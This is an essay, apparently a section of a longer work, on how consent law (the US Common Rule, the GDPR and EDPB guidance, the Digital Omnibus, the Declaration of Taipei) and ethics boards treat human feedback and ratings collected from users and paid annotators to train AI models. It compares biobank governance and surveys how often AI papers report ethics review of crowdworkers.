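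A second laboratory later asks to use the comparisons to study how people judge medical advice. The exemption for later use applies only if the board finds that privacy is adequately protected and that the study falls within the broad consent. The laboratory's plan also must not include returning individual results to participants. If the study falls outside the consent, the researchers must seek new consent or use another route.

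The second check closely resembles the review of scope in Mikkelsen and colleagues' deep broad consent, and someone other than the researcher carries it out. The American rule does not include their other addition, continuing information. It lets an institution not tell participants about particular studies, as long as the form warned them that it wouldn't.

### Why refusals discourage institutions from asking

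If a person has refused broad consent, an ethics board cannot later waive consent for storing or reusing that person's identifiable material. This seems fair, since it would be strange to ask people for consent and then have the board decide, after they refused, that it wasn't needed.

The rule gives institutions a reason not to ask for broad consent. A hospital that asks 10,000 patients and gets 1,000 refusals has to record those refusals for as long as it holds the material, and check them whenever a researcher in any department applies for a waiver. If a second hospital never asks, its ethics board may waive consent for all 10,000 of its patients, provided that the research involves minimal risk, couldn't practicably be done without the waiver, and meets the rule's other conditions. The first hospital has treated its patients with more respect, but it has more work to do and fewer records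 it can use.

It can also be hard to say who has refused. Bloomberg Law's *SACHRP Releases Guidance on Broad Consent Under Revised Common Rule*, an article on advice from a federal committee, lists the implications of refusal among the points that needed clarifying. Some of the Düsseldorf patients took their forms home and never returned them. They hadn't agreed, but it would be hard to justify saying that all of them had refused.

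The University of Oregon's *Broad Consent* explains why the university's ethics board did not plan to adopt the new option, except perhaps in limited cases. The option would require a "sophisticated tracking system", and researchers could already get consent for a specific study, ask for a waiver, or remove the identifiers. A single example doesn't establish how common this decision is, but the board's reasons apply to nearly every American institution, since all of them have the same three alternatives.

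American biobanks can still use broad consent in the everyday sense, by writing a form that describes a range of future research and relying on one of the older routes when a study is proposed. Institutions had used open-ended consent forms for many years before the revision, according to expert advice to HHS from 2017. Biobanks can skip the official version, which requires compulsory statements and a lasting record of refusals.

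The incentive is, if anything, stronger for feedback, because removing names from ratings is easy and usually leaves them almost as useful for training. The Common Rule mostly does not cover companies that train models with their own money, and whether a rater counts as a human subject depends on the rule's definitions. The provision is therefore more useful to developers as a template for consent than as a legal requirement.

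### Specific consent and Recital 33

The GDPR starts from a stricter position. Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and a person must give it for one or more specific purposes. "We may use your data to develop future technologies" does not name a specific purpose.

Recital 33 of the GDPR, one of the explanatory passages before the articles, allows for the fact that researchers often cannot fully identify their purposes when they collect data. Under it, people should be able to consent to certain areas of scientific research, if the research follows recognised ethical standards, and should be able to limit their consent to some areas or parts of a project. Courts can use a recital to interpret an article but not to override it, so Recital 33 relaxes the requirement for a specific purpose without abolishing it.

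*Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (EDPB, 2026) addresses how far the GDPR relaxes its demand for specific consent. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities that enforce the GDPR, adopted the guidelines on 15 April 2026 and invited comments until 25 June (EDPB, 2026). It does not appear to have adopted a final version yet. Its guidelines on legitimate interest, another ground for using data, took 25 months to get from the consultation draft to the final text, so the research guidelines could remain a draft for some time.

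The draft has some support from business. In its response to the consultation, CIPL (2026), a privacy think tank with corporate members, welcomed the attempt at legal certainty because countries interpret the research rules differently. Much of the opposition to a wide definition of research has arisen in the European Parliament, where members are arguing over whether to write one into the GDPR itself.

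### Whether training a chatbot is scientific research

Recital 33 covers only scientific research, so a developer first has to show that its work qualifies. The EDPB lists six factors for judging this. If an activity meets all six, the Board presumes that it is scientific research. Otherwise the organisation has to justify calling it research, and its case gets stronger with each factor the activity meets.

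One of the EDPB's examples concerns generative AI. A start-up wants to study bias in its models and applies to a foundation for funding. It works with qualified researchers at a university, submits the project to the university's ethics board, and publishes a peer-reviewed paper. The EDPB counts this as scientific research, even though the start-up may also use the results commercially. It does not count it as scientific research when a retailer's marketing staff analyse customers' purchases to plan a campaign, keep the results to themselves, and get no independent review.

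Training a commercial chatbot on people's ratings falls between these examples. The right-hand column below applies the six factors to a company that trains its product internally and publishes little about its methods.

| Factor | The start-up's study of bias | Commercial training on ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Methodical and systematic approach | Established scientific methods | Usually met, since developers run controlled comparisons |
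| Adherence to ethical standards | Review by a university board | Doubtful without some comparable review |
| Verifiability and transparency | Peer-reviewed paper | Weak, because outsiders can't check the data or methods |
| Autonomy and independence | Researchers choose questions and methods | Weak where product plans decide the questions |
| Aim of adding to society's knowledge and wellbeing | Results that other researchers can use | Arguable; a commercial aim doesn't rule it out |
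| Potential to add to knowledge or apply it in new ways | New findings about bias | Often met |

On this reading, ordinary product training clearly meets two factors and might meet a third. A company could improve its position by publishing its methods and setting up an ethics review, but it would still have to let its researchers choose their questions and publish unwelcome answers. Few companies would do that for a routine chatbot update, though it would be easier for a separate study of, say, why users prefer flattering replies.

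NVIDIA published its comparison dataset, which is a reason to call the work research. But if the annotators had consented only to an area of research, the open licence would have allowed uses they hadn't agreed to.

A company can use the same ratings for products and for scientific research, but the GDPR makes it easier to move them from products to research than the other way. When an organisation collects data for a product and later uses them for scientific research, the law presumes that the new purpose is compatible with the original one, though the organisation still needs a lawful ground for the research. The presumption doesn't apply to data collected for research and later used for a product. A volunteer who rated answers in an academic study is therefore better protected against commercial reuse than a chatbot user is against academic reuse.

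### The price of broad consent in Europe

If a project does qualify as research, the EDPB allows broad consent but expects the organisation to make up for what the form leaves out.

The organisation has to describe the future research as clearly as it can. It may name a field, such as oncology or criminology, or an expected outcome, such as better treatments from genetic research. "Scientific research" alone is too vague. A developer collecting human feedback might name research on factual errors in chatbot answers, or on how to make models refuse dangerous requests. Research on "AI" would presumably be too broad, since it could include almost anything a developer does.

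Before each project starts, the organisation has to consider whether the project falls within the described area and within participants' reasonable expectations. The EDPB recommends consulting groups that represent participants where possible. Research can take an unexpected direction if it meets both conditions; otherwise, the organisation should ask for new consent. A study of factual errors could therefore move from old chatbots to much more capable ones without new consent, unless the change in ability changed what contributors could reasonably expect. The draft gives no test for when this happens, which is the most important question for frontier models.

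People must also be able to follow what happens to their data. The EDPB wants organisations to provide detailed information about individual projects, for instance on a website, and a way to receive updates, such as a newsletter. Organisations should also consider having an independent trustee control access, setting an expiry date for the consent, or creating an oversight body that includes a representative of the participants.

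The Board gives the example of a network of university hospitals that keeps coded patient records for later research. Patients agree to a list of medical disciplines, and the network asks them again if it adds one. An independent ethics committee must approve each project. The hospitals add new records for five years, and if a patient visits after that, they ask for consent to add records for another five. They may use the records they already have for longer.

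This is close to deep broad consent, with an expiry date on the collection of new data. The main weakness is that the organisation usually decides whether its own project is within scope. The EDPB tells organisations to assess whether they need independent oversight, but doesn't require it in every case. In the hospital network, an ethics committee checks each project, but a company that met only the minimum requirements could judge its own.

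The EDPB uses "dynamic consent" to mean asking people about each new project, or each new stage of one, once its purpose is known. That is narrower than Budin-Ljøsne and colleagues' definition. The EDPB considers dynamic consent often appropriate where researchers keep in regular contact with participants over many years. It also allows researchers to combine broad consent for work inside the agreed area with a new request for anything else. CHRIS already works roughly like this. The case for dynamic consent is much weaker for thousands of annotators who have moved on to other jobs, because that regular contact doesn't exist.

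### Pay and pressure

Consent under European rules must also be freely given, and this requirement affects the three kinds of contributor differently. The EDPB thinks that money to replace income lost by taking part in research would not normally affect a person's choice, but that payment is more likely to do so if it makes up a significant part of someone's regular income. That is true of many paid annotators more than of volunteers who spend an hour on a study. Where one side has so much more power that there are doubts about whether consent is free, the Board advises organisations not to rely on it.

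Users may feel pressure to consent because they want to use the product. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) says an organisation may not make a service conditional on consent to research that isn't needed to provide the service, and should ask for that consent separately. For the consent to be valid, a chatbot company would therefore have to let people refuse and still use the chatbot.

These rules protect contributors from a sham choice, but they may also mean that the annotators with the least power to refuse are never asked. An annotator who depends on the work for income may be unable to give valid consent, in which case the developer must find a legal basis that doesn't require it.

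### Legitimate interest

Consent is one of six grounds on which the GDPR allows an organisation to use personal data. Private developers most often discuss legitimate interest, and the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a consultation draft from July, confirm that companies often use this ground when they scrape the web for training data. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024 on processing of personal data based on Article 6(1)(f) GDPR* (2026), adopted in final form in November, explain how it works. No ground ranks above another, so a developer doesn't have to show that asking for consent would have been impossible.

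A company that relies on legitimate interest to train on personal data must meet three conditions. For example, a user might tell a chatbot about a problem at work and click thumbs-up on the better of two replies. First, the company's interest must be lawful, clearly articulated, and real at the time. Making its current assistant more accurate would probably qualify. Second, the company must need the personal data for that purpose. If it could train the model just as effectively without the user's name and the details of the employer, it must remove them. Third, it must weigh its interest against the user's interests and rights, considering what the user could reasonably expect, how the use might affect them, and any measures that reduce the harm.

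Because of the first condition, legitimate interest doesn't authorise open-ended use either, which may surprise developers who turn to it because they can't tell people about every future use. A company cannot clearly articulate an interest in a use it hasn't thought of, and an interest that may arise in three years isn't a present one. When a new purpose arises, the company has to check that it is compatible with the original one and that a lawful ground still covers it.

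A developer that relies on specific consent would have to ask the contributor again before using feedback for a new purpose. A developer that relies on legitimate interest makes that decision itself, records its reasoning, and tells people what it is doing. Contributors can then object, and a regulator can disagree. An objection doesn't always succeed, whereas a person can withdraw consent without giving a reason.

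Developers who ask for consent can be more tightly bound than those who don't. The EDPB's draft on research warns that an organisation that relied on consent often can't use that consent as the legal basis for a new research project, because the project may exceed what people agreed to. An organisation that relied on legitimate interest can in many cases rely on it again. This is a milder version of the American problem with refusals, in that a precise promise limits what an organisation can do later and so gives it a reason not to make one.

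There is still a decent argument for legitimate interest. It makes the developer responsible for checking that a use is necessary and fair, even if the contributor never reads about it. Consent can encourage a company to treat a click as permission for anything in the small print. For a user who would have accepted any form, a serious balancing test may offer more protection than consent.

But the argument works best for data from people whom a developer can't easily contact, such as the strangers who wrote millions of scraped web pages. A company that collects ratings is already in contact with its contributors and could easily ask for their consent. It usually doesn't have to, because the law doesn't rank consent above other legal grounds for processing data.

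### Contract

The GDPR allows an organisation to use personal data when this is necessary to perform a contract with the person concerned. Paid annotators have an agreement about their work, so this seems the obvious legal ground for using their data. To pay an annotator, a data vendor needs their bank details and a record of finished tasks. If the job is to produce training comparisons, the vendor presumably needs to deliver those too.

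This doesn't stretch very far. The annotator's contract is often with the vendor, which leaves the developer with no contract of its own to rely on. Even where the developer hires people directly, the annotator has done the work and received the money long before anyone trains the next model but two. It is hard to see how that later training could be necessary to perform a finished contract. (Ownership is a separate matter. An annotator may have signed over every right in the ratings, and the GDPR still applies to whatever personal data they contain.)

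The argument is even weaker for users. In a 2023 case about Meta, the EU's Court of Justice held that data use must be objectively indispensable to something integral to the contract, and that mentioning a use in the terms isn't enough. A chatbot can answer a question without training a later model on the user's reaction to the answer. Companies will therefore probably rely on contract as the legal basis for running the service or paying the worker, and on legitimate interest for training.

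### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus in November 2025. Its part on AI deadlines is already law, but the part on data protection isn't. EU governments agreed on their version on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They can't start negotiating the final text until the European Parliament has its own position (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). The German AI website KIberblick expects Parliament's position in February 2027 (*Daten-Omnibus*, 2026), citing Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026).

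The governments' text would add an article to the GDPR stating that companies may rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI. Many already do, but lawyers have disputed it. The campaign group noyb argues in *AI* (2026) that the law would automatically treat AI companies' interests as overriding, and its founder Max Schrems calls this "digital expropriation". According to KIberblick, the balancing test would remain because it is part of the legitimate interest ground that the new article refers to.

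KIberblick's reading of the law seems better, if its summary of the text is right. But a regulator would find it harder to tell a company that training on people's chats fails the balancing test if legislators had specifically named AI training as an example of what the legal ground is for. noyb may therefore be right about the outcome of many cases, even if it is wrong about the word "automatically".

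The two also disagree about the safeguards. noyb dismisses the right to object as something people would have anyway, which is true where a company relies on legitimate interest. But KIberblick reports that the right would apply to AI whatever legal ground a company used, which would be new for people whose data it uses under a contract. An annotator might then be able to object to a use that the contract allows.

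A less noticed change could matter more for annotators. The governments want to specify when coded data stop being personal data for a recipient. If the recipient can't identify the person behind the code, the GDPR would not apply to its use of the data. A developer that gets ratings from a vendor under worker numbers could therefore have no GDPR duties to the annotators, even though it decides what to train, much as it might escape a privacy claim under the Sixth Circuit's reasoning. The vendor would still have duties, and the data would become personal again if the developer passed them to someone who could work out the names.

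A narrow exception would cover health data and other sensitive information that ends up in a training set by accident. Companies could not use the exception to deliberately collect such data for training. They would have to delete what they found or, if that wasn't technically possible, keep it out of the model's answers and away from third parties. A user's remarks to a chatbot about months of bad sleep would probably count as health data.

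The Omnibus would also put a definition of scientific research in the GDPR for the first time. *What Counts as Scientific Research?* (Wyber, 2026) describes the Commission's proposal, under which research would have to contribute to knowledge or apply it in new ways, aim to benefit society's knowledge and wellbeing, and follow ethical standards. It could also support innovation and serve commercial interests. The definition leaves out three of the EDPB's six factors: a systematic method, openness to checking, and the researchers' independence. Internal product training does worst on two of these, so a company would have a much better chance of having its training count as research.

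Some members of the European Parliament have proposed stating explicitly that developing, training and testing AI can be research if it meets the general conditions. Others have proposed excluding the development and training of AI. The two members leading the work also disagree about the definition. Aura Salla prefers one based on the OECD's template for research and development, while Marina Kaljurand would limit the term to autonomous work in the public interest and drop the sentence about commercial interests. Wyber, writing for a group that represents researchers and libraries, worries that excluding AI would conflict with Europe's efforts to recruit AI scientists.

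Both worries are reasonable, and a definition based on how people do the work would partly address them. Science Europe, an association of research funders and research organisations, asks for roughly that in its *Position Statement Digital Omnibus*, published in late November. It wants the definition to depend on methods, openness and independence rather than on expected uses. A university group studying reward models would qualify, as would a company laboratory that worked in the same way, but a secret training run for a product would not, however much it advanced the technology.

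### Ethical consent and the Declaration of Taipei

The EDPB distinguishes consent to take part in a study, which ethical standards often require, from consent as a legal ground for using data under the GDPR. A research team can rely on legitimate interest as its legal ground and still need each participant's consent to join the study. That consent then serves as an extra safeguard.

The World Medical Association's Declaration of Taipei is the main international statement of what open-ended consent should involve for stored health data and samples. The association, which represents doctors' organisations, adopted the first version in 2002 and the current one in Taipei in 2016. Its better-known Declaration of Helsinki, on medical research generally, now refers to the Declaration of Taipei for collections with many and indefinite uses.

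The Declaration of Taipei accepts consent to uses that cannot be specified in advance, but only if people have received adequate information about the collection's purpose, risks, contents, privacy protections and governance, and about who can get access. Where relevant, they should also be told about commercial use and transfers to other institutions or countries. They also need to be warned that if the custodians make the material unidentifiable, they may be unable to find out what happens to it or to withdraw. Nearly all of this information concerns the institution rather than the individual studies, which fits the governance defence of broad consent.

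The Declaration of Taipei requires stricter oversight than either legal system. An independent ethics committee must approve both the creation of the database or biobank and its later uses. The committee must also check whether the original consent is sufficient for those uses, and it must have the right to monitor the work. American boards can skip much of this under the exemptions, and the EDPB leaves a good deal of it to the organisation's own assessment.

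The declaration is a statement of professional ethics addressed mainly to doctors, and the association was revising it in 2026. A general collection of chatbot ratings isn't a health database, so a developer could ignore the declaration without breaching it. That would be much harder for a hospital that asked its doctors and patients to rate a medical chatbot and stored the ratings with identifiable records.

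## How ethics boards handle open-ended collections and paid annotators

Under the Declaration of Taipei, an independent committee should approve both a store of health data and its later uses. At UK Biobank, one of the world's largest biobanks, an ethics committee approves the store, but the store's own staff judge most of the later uses. Paid annotators are less likely than biobank donors to be covered by ethics review, because many American boards don't count them as research subjects.

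### One approval for many studies

UK Biobank began recruiting its 500,000 volunteers in 2006. A research ethics committee in north-west England approved it as a "research tissue bank" in 2011 and renewed the approval in 2016 and 2021. UK Biobank's *Ethics* explains that researchers who use the bank can normally rely on this approval instead of getting their own. One exception is a study that would contact participants again.

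The North West - Haydock Research Ethics Committee (2021) considered the latest renewal of UK Biobank's approval in June. Eight members attended, including a clinical ethicist, a statistician, a gynaecologist and a designer, who chaired the meeting. They reviewed about 100 documents, including the consent form from November 2006, the participants' newsletter, the rules on access and the wording of appointment reminders. They asked for one change, a sentence on the withdrawal form saying that nobody has to give a reason for withdrawing. The approval lasts five years, and UK Biobank must send the committee annual progress reports and tell it about substantial amendments.

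The committee approved a procedure for choosing studies. Suppose a company wants to train a model on UK Biobank's brain scans to predict dementia. UK Biobank says its staff first check that applicants have a record in health research, work for a legitimate research organisation and don't appear on international sanctions lists. In-house scientists then judge whether the project is health-related research in the public interest. They consider whether it could benefit society and whether it might do harm, for instance by reinforcing stereotypes about a group. Under UK Biobank's *Access Procedures* (2011), the process and criteria are the same for companies and universities.

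According to UK Biobank's *Access to the resource*, the principal investigator, or someone acting for them, recommends a decision on access requests, and the Access Committee has to confirm it. This committee is part of UK Biobank's own board. It decides the harder cases itself: requests for samples that will run out, requests to contact participants again, and potentially contentious research.

"Health-related research in the public interest" is a broad category, and people inside the institution usually decide what falls within it. Until 2018, an independent council also monitored whether UK Biobank kept to its ethical framework. The council recommended that an advisory committee of UK Biobank's board replace it, because UK Biobank had developed so quickly that oversight would work better from inside. That may be true, but participants lost a monitor that reported to the public.

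Our Future Health, another British health programme, includes members of the public and participants on the board that controls access, as described in *The Access Board*. The board may approve only research that is in line with the consent participants gave, so it has to consider directly whether each proposal falls within that consent. This is similar to the scope review in deep broad consent.

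A scope check can also be too literal. In *The research relationship*, Thompson, Lyle and colleagues use a case from UK Biobank to argue that trying to reconcile new research with old consent can obscure important ethical issues, particularly how the research fits participants' understanding. Reviewers who study the wording of a 2006 form may correctly decide that it permits a use nobody who signed it would have expected. The Havasupai had this problem with a consent form that mentioned behavioural disorders.

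Ethics committees sometimes push biobanks towards narrower consent. Oikawa and Takimoto (2026), in *Navigating tensions between scientific advancement and ethical practice in biobanking*, interviewed staff at four Japanese biobanks in early 2021. One biobank had let donors of spinal fluid choose whether companies could have it, at a time when its ethics committee was very strict about supplying companies. Another preferred joint projects to handing out samples, so that it could monitor how researchers used them. At a third, a manager admitted that the need to cut running costs had decided several governance questions. Four biobanks are too few to show how common any of this is, but tiered consent evidently doesn't always start with demands from donors.

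### When a rater is a human subject

People who rate chatbot answers come before an American ethics board only if the work is research and they are its human subjects. The Common Rule defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". A human subject is a living person *about whom* a researcher does one of two things:

1. obtains information through intervention or interaction with the person, and uses, studies or analyses it; or
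2. obtains, uses, studies, analyses or generates identifiable private information.

A researcher who sends someone a rating task interacts with that person and will use the answers. Unless the researcher also holds identifiable private information, the rater therefore counts as a human subject only if the answers are "about" the rater.

Kaushik, Lipton and London (2023), in *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers*, argue that information *from* crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks through an online platform, is often not *about* them. In one of their examples, researchers pay people to mark the parts of speech in a text, then train a model on the labels, which are about grammar rather than the workers. In another, researchers asked people to write seven truths and seven lies each, then analysed how deception varied with age and gender, so those people were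 clearly human subjects.

Workers are also subjects when researchers experiment on how they work. One team paid some workers 15 cents for each question they wrote about a passage, and paid others an additional 15 cents whenever a model answered one of their questions incorrectly. The team was studying how the two pay arrangements affected what workers wrote, so both the data and the analysis were about the workers.

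Comparisons of chatbot answers are harder to classify. A judgment about which of two programs runs correctly is about the programs, but a judgment about which of two replies is kinder also reveals what the person judging considers kind. A reward model trained on such judgments predicts what people prefer, so one could fairly describe it as a model of people. But a trained annotator who applies a developer's written standard may be reporting what the standard requires rather than a personal taste. One collection can easily include judgments of correctness, judgments of personal taste and applications of a written standard.

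### The argument from symmetry

For ordinary labelling, Kaushik and colleagues defend their view by comparing paid workers with researchers, who often label small datasets themselves. They argue that when both do the same task, whether they count as human subjects should depend on the task and not on who does it, so either both do or neither does.

Kaushik and colleagues give three reasons for not treating a researcher who labels her own data as a human subject. She doesn't seem to be experimenting on herself. Her labels help build the study's tools, such as a training set, and are not the evidence it analyses. And if supplying useful information made someone a human subject, every member of every research team would be one, since colleagues constantly give each other information for their research. Kaushik and colleagues find this absurd, and conclude that paid workers are best seen as extra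 members of the team.

Researchers already accept that co-authors who annotate data are not human subjects. *TherapyGym* (2026), a study of therapy chatbots, used two therapist co-authors as annotators, and the team reasoned that it therefore had no outside human subjects and needed no further approval. *Taming CoT Obfuscation in VLMs* (2026) gives a similar reason for going without review. By the argument from symmetry, strangers paid to do the same work would not have been subjects either.

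The argument is convincing for labels that any competent person could supply, but it is weaker when the answers depend on who gives them. A developer who wants to know which replies Kenyan users find polite can't find out by having two researchers in California do the labeling. NVIDIA's annotators came from 77 countries or regions. If a developer wants that variety because people's preferences differ, the comparisons are partly information about the annotators.

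The argument also doesn't show that workers need no protection. A co-author helps choose the project, gets credit for it and can usually refuse a task without losing a day's pay. Kaushik and colleagues agree that paid workers face risks, but they want employment rules and workplace safety law to address those risks. That makes sense for low pay or distressing material, but it does little for an annotator who objects to what their labels are used to train five years later, because employment rules rarely give workers control over how an employer uses their finished work.

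### The opposing view

In *Beyond Fair Pay*, Shmueli, Fell and colleagues (2021) call the status of crowdworkers a "gray area" in some cases and accept that some tasks may not need an application to a board. But they think researchers are too quick to assume that a task reveals nothing about the person doing it. Kaushik and colleagues describe the paper as suggesting that all crowdwork in machine learning is human subjects research, which is a stronger position than the paper takes.

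They point out that someone who labels hate speech may reveal their politics, and someone who writes a story from photographs may reveal much more. Even a dull task produces a record of how long the person took. They rate the risk of exposing sensitive information as low for factual labels, medium for subjective labels and evaluations, and high when people write their own text. On that scale, NVIDIA's annotators did a medium-risk task when they graded answers and a high-risk task when they then justified their grades in writing.

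Shmueli and colleagues also argue that worker IDs are identifiable private information. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which most of the papers in their survey used, gives researchers a permanent code for each worker. The code belongs to an account that also holds the worker's name, email address and bank details, and searching for it online could sometimes lead to product reviews the worker had written. If they are right, a researcher who keeps the code falls under the second part of the definition, even if the task was only to label nouns. Researchers can avoid this by storing substitute codes that nobody can trace back.

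Shmueli and colleagues expect that most language tasks would qualify for an exemption from full review, but they insist that a board must grant it. Kaushik and colleagues agree when the work involves human subjects. The two groups therefore differ more over whether someone outside the project should look at it first than over how much review most projects need. Shmueli and colleagues also acknowledge that if every crowdworker counted as a subject, slow boards could put university researchers at a disadvantage to companies.

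### What American boards decide

Ethics boards disagree about what counts as human subjects research. Kaushik and colleagues compare two policies from 2022. Whittier College's policy said that interviews about things, products or policies might not count, and gave the example of asking students about cafeteria menus. Loyola University's policy counted any project that collected data for publication and interacted with people through surveys, interviews, assessments or observation. Asking annotators to compare two chatbot answers looks much like asking them about a product, so the same project could need review at Loyola but not at Whittier.

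New York University went further than Whittier. *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol* (2021) reports that the university's board confirmed that building language datasets with crowdworkers was exempt from its oversight, including experiments on how to collect the data. Kaushik and colleagues would presumably object because such experiments study the workers, and Shmueli and colleagues because the researchers stored worker IDs.

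Another board decided that the study in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (2023), which compared people with models, wasn't human subjects research because its main aim was to study the models. This is a generous reading, since the comparison required measuring how people performed. A board that reasoned this way would probably reach the same decision about almost any collection of human feedback, because the main aim is nearly always to improve or test a model.

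At some universities, a board may never consider whether a project involves human subjects. The University of Washington's *WORKSHEET Human Subjects Research Determination*, last updated in February 2026, lets researchers decide this themselves, though the 2025 version mentions one exception. This saves time in obvious cases, but it also leaves disputed cases to the researchers who want the data.

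### One study split in two

Even where everyone agrees that studying workers requires review, researchers can avoid it by dividing the project. Kaushik and colleagues give the example of several well-known language datasets from 2018 and 2019. The teams that made these datasets paid people to write questions or sentences, trained models on the results, and released the data with anonymous worker numbers. The teams may not have needed review because they used only information from the workers.

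Another team then downloaded the datasets and studied the workers. It found that models trained on one group's writing did not generalise to another group's, and it trained models to recognise which worker had written a text. This team had never interacted with the workers and didn't know their names, so it may not have needed review either, although a single team that did both parts would have.

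Neither half of the work meets the definition, because the first team interacts with people but doesn't analyse anything about them, and the second analyses them but has no interaction with them and no identifiable information. As a result, no board checks how the first team treated the workers. This matters more when the work is unpleasant. In one project, crowdworkers tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies, and the researchers also sorted human remarks into types of offensive language. Anyone with the full dataset might be able to work out which workers were best at each kind of abuse.

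Feedback collections are well suited to studying the raters themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues did this, and anyone who downloads HelpSteer2 can do the same with its individual ratings.

Kaushik and colleagues' first remedy is to add "releases" to the Common Rule, so that it covers a researcher who "uses, studies, analyzes, or releases" the information. A team planning to publish data that others could use to study the workers would then need a board's approval to collect it, even if the team removed the names. Teams that later used the data would still need no review unless they tried to identify people.

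This would improve how boards protect people during the work, but it would not check whether a later study fits what those people agreed to. The definition would still contain the words "about whom", so boards that think comparisons are only about chatbots could keep excusing them. Kaushik and colleagues recognise this, and ask the federal office responsible for the rule to explain what "about" means.

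### Reviewing a portfolio

A team can also use the loophole without releasing any data. It submits a first plan to collect people's ratings and information about the raters, but to analyse only the ratings. Later it removes the names and submits a second plan to analyse the raters. It might be that neither plan needs review, and the extra word wouldn't prevent this because the data never leave the team.

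Kaushik and colleagues propose that boards judge a whole portfolio of studies together. They borrow the idea from drug development, where a portfolio is a series of trials with common objectives. If any of the planned studies is about the workers, the board would treat the workers as human subjects from the start.

A portfolio works when a team already has the second study in mind, but the usual difficulty with human feedback is that the team doesn't. Suppose a university laboratory collects comparisons in 2026 to make a chatbot more accurate. In 2028 it notices that some raters consistently prefer flattery, and it wants to find out what they have in common. The laboratory could not honestly have included this study in its 2026 portfolio. It could have protected itself by listing every question it might ask, but then the board would have had to weigh the risks of dozens of studies that nobody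 had designed.

Kaushik and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest that researchers agree with the board beforehand on what would change the project's status, and go back when their questions change. In effect, this replaces a single judgement about a set of studies with continuing oversight of the stored data, much as UK Biobank checks each new proposal against fixed criteria. This seems better, but it works only if somebody controls the data and the researchers notice when a new question is about people. For example, an engineer who ranks raters by consistency may think of it as cleaning the data.

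### How often researchers mention review

Early papers rarely reported ethics review of crdwdwork. Shmueli and colleagues examined 6,776 papers published from 2015 to 2020 at three leading language technology conferences. Of the 703 that used crowdworkers, 14 mentioned review or exemption by an ethics board. Some of the other 689 studies may have had approval without mentioning it, and others may not have needed it.

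Hawkins and Mittelstadt (2023), in *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment*, made a similar count at two large AI conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR. They compared the results with CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction, and with psychology papers in Springer journals.

| Papers using crowdworkers | Years | Mention board review |
|---|---|---|
| Language conferences | 2015–2020 | 14 of 703 (2%) |
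| ICLR | 2018–2022 | 6 of 128 (5%) |
| NeurIPS | 2018–2021 | 15 of 143 (10%) |
| CHI | 2022 | 28 of 66 (42%) |
| Springer psychology journals | 2021 | 193 of 268 (72%) |

Part of the gap comes from the kind of task studied. About 95% of the psychology papers studied how people behaved, whereas 70% of those at the AI conferences asked people to evaluate something, usually a model's output. But the type of task can't explain the whole gap, because it remains when only studies of behaviour are compared. Among these, 73% of the psychology papers mentioned ethics review, compared with 10 of 22 at NeurIPS and none of 9 at ICLR.

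*Human participants in AI research* (2023) checked whether recent AI papers that collected original data from people reported independent ethical review, informed consent and payment. It concludes that the low levels of reporting raise concerns about the field's ethical norms. It also argues that AI research needs its own guidelines, partly because the field relies on crowdsourced datasets and companies play a large role in it.

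The largest recent audit can't be used to update the original figure because it didn't record ethics review. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025. They recorded 26 things, including pay, training and recruitment. Reporting improved over the period, but they found no evidence that an ethics checklist introduced by the language conferences in 2022 led to a substantial immediate gain.

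### What conference checklists achieve

In 2021, NeurIPS added a checklist on which researchers were asked about their instructions to workers, about pay, and about risks and board approval "if applicable". The share of crowdsourcing papers that mentioned pay rose from 12% to 54% in a year, while the share that mentioned board review went from 18% to 19%. Everyone who hires workers knows what they paid, but a researcher who believes that annotators aren't human subjects can honestly decide that a question about approval doesn't apply.

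The current version asks whether a paper describes the risks to participants, whether the researchers disclosed them, and whether they obtained approval. *MemArena* (2026), a test of AI assistants with personal memory, answered yes but explained that no review had been sought. The paper considered the risk minimal because three unpaid annotators had marked answers about entirely simulated data. The risk probably was minimal, but counting the yes answers would give a misleading total.

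ICLR's code of ethics is clearer about who counts as a participant, because it specifically includes annotators. Under the code, researchers should assess and report whether work involving people needs approval. But only 1 of 40 crowdsourcing papers mentioned ethics review in 2021, the year ICLR introduced the code, and 3 of 24 did in 2022. The questions at both conferences concern the study in the paper, so a team could answer all of them well without having told its annotators that the data might later train something else.

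### Guidance and sample wording on AI

American ethics boards have recently published much advice on AI. Most of it concerns AI tools that researchers use in a study, as in the University of Michigan's *AI Use in Human Research Studies*, or models that researchers train on data from patients and participants.

Slides from UC San Diego (2025) describe a researcher who uses a de-identified dataset to train an algorithm that detects bias. The data are about individuals, but the researcher neither interacts with them nor holds identifiable information, so the work falls outside the definition of human-subjects research. The reasoning is reversed for paid annotators, because the researcher interacts with them but the data supposedly aren't about them. If a company gave a university group chatbot users' thumbs-up clicks without names, the group would probably avoid review for the same reason as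 the researcher in the slides.

When the data are identifiable, a board can still waive consent if the research meets the Common Rule's conditions. Rahimzadeh, Jaffe and Spector-Bagdady, in *Data Procurement and Consent*, warn that patients may then not understand that their data trained an AI system, or may get only a general notice about research when they register at a hospital. They suggest that researchers find better ways to inform patients, which would cost little and wouldn't require collecting signatures.

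The University of Kentucky offers sample wording for researchers who do ask. One sentence states that the researchers will use participants' data to "train and refine our artificial intelligence (AI) models" and leaves a blank for what the models are meant to improve. Others warn that AI may make it possible to identify people from data that doesn't include their names, that the models may have commercial uses for which participants won't be paid, and that it may be impossible to remove data after training.

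This wording is more candid than a promise to "improve our services", and the university tells researchers to adapt it to each study. For feedback, the important words are "our" and whatever goes in the blank. If a laboratory wrote "to improve the accuracy of medical answers", a participant could reasonably expect it not to give the data to another developer or train a companion chatbot on them. The sample also includes a warning that an AI tool may change unpredictably during a study, but this covers only the tool in that study. A laboratory that wanted to keep comparisons for later, more capable models would have to add a sentence about them.

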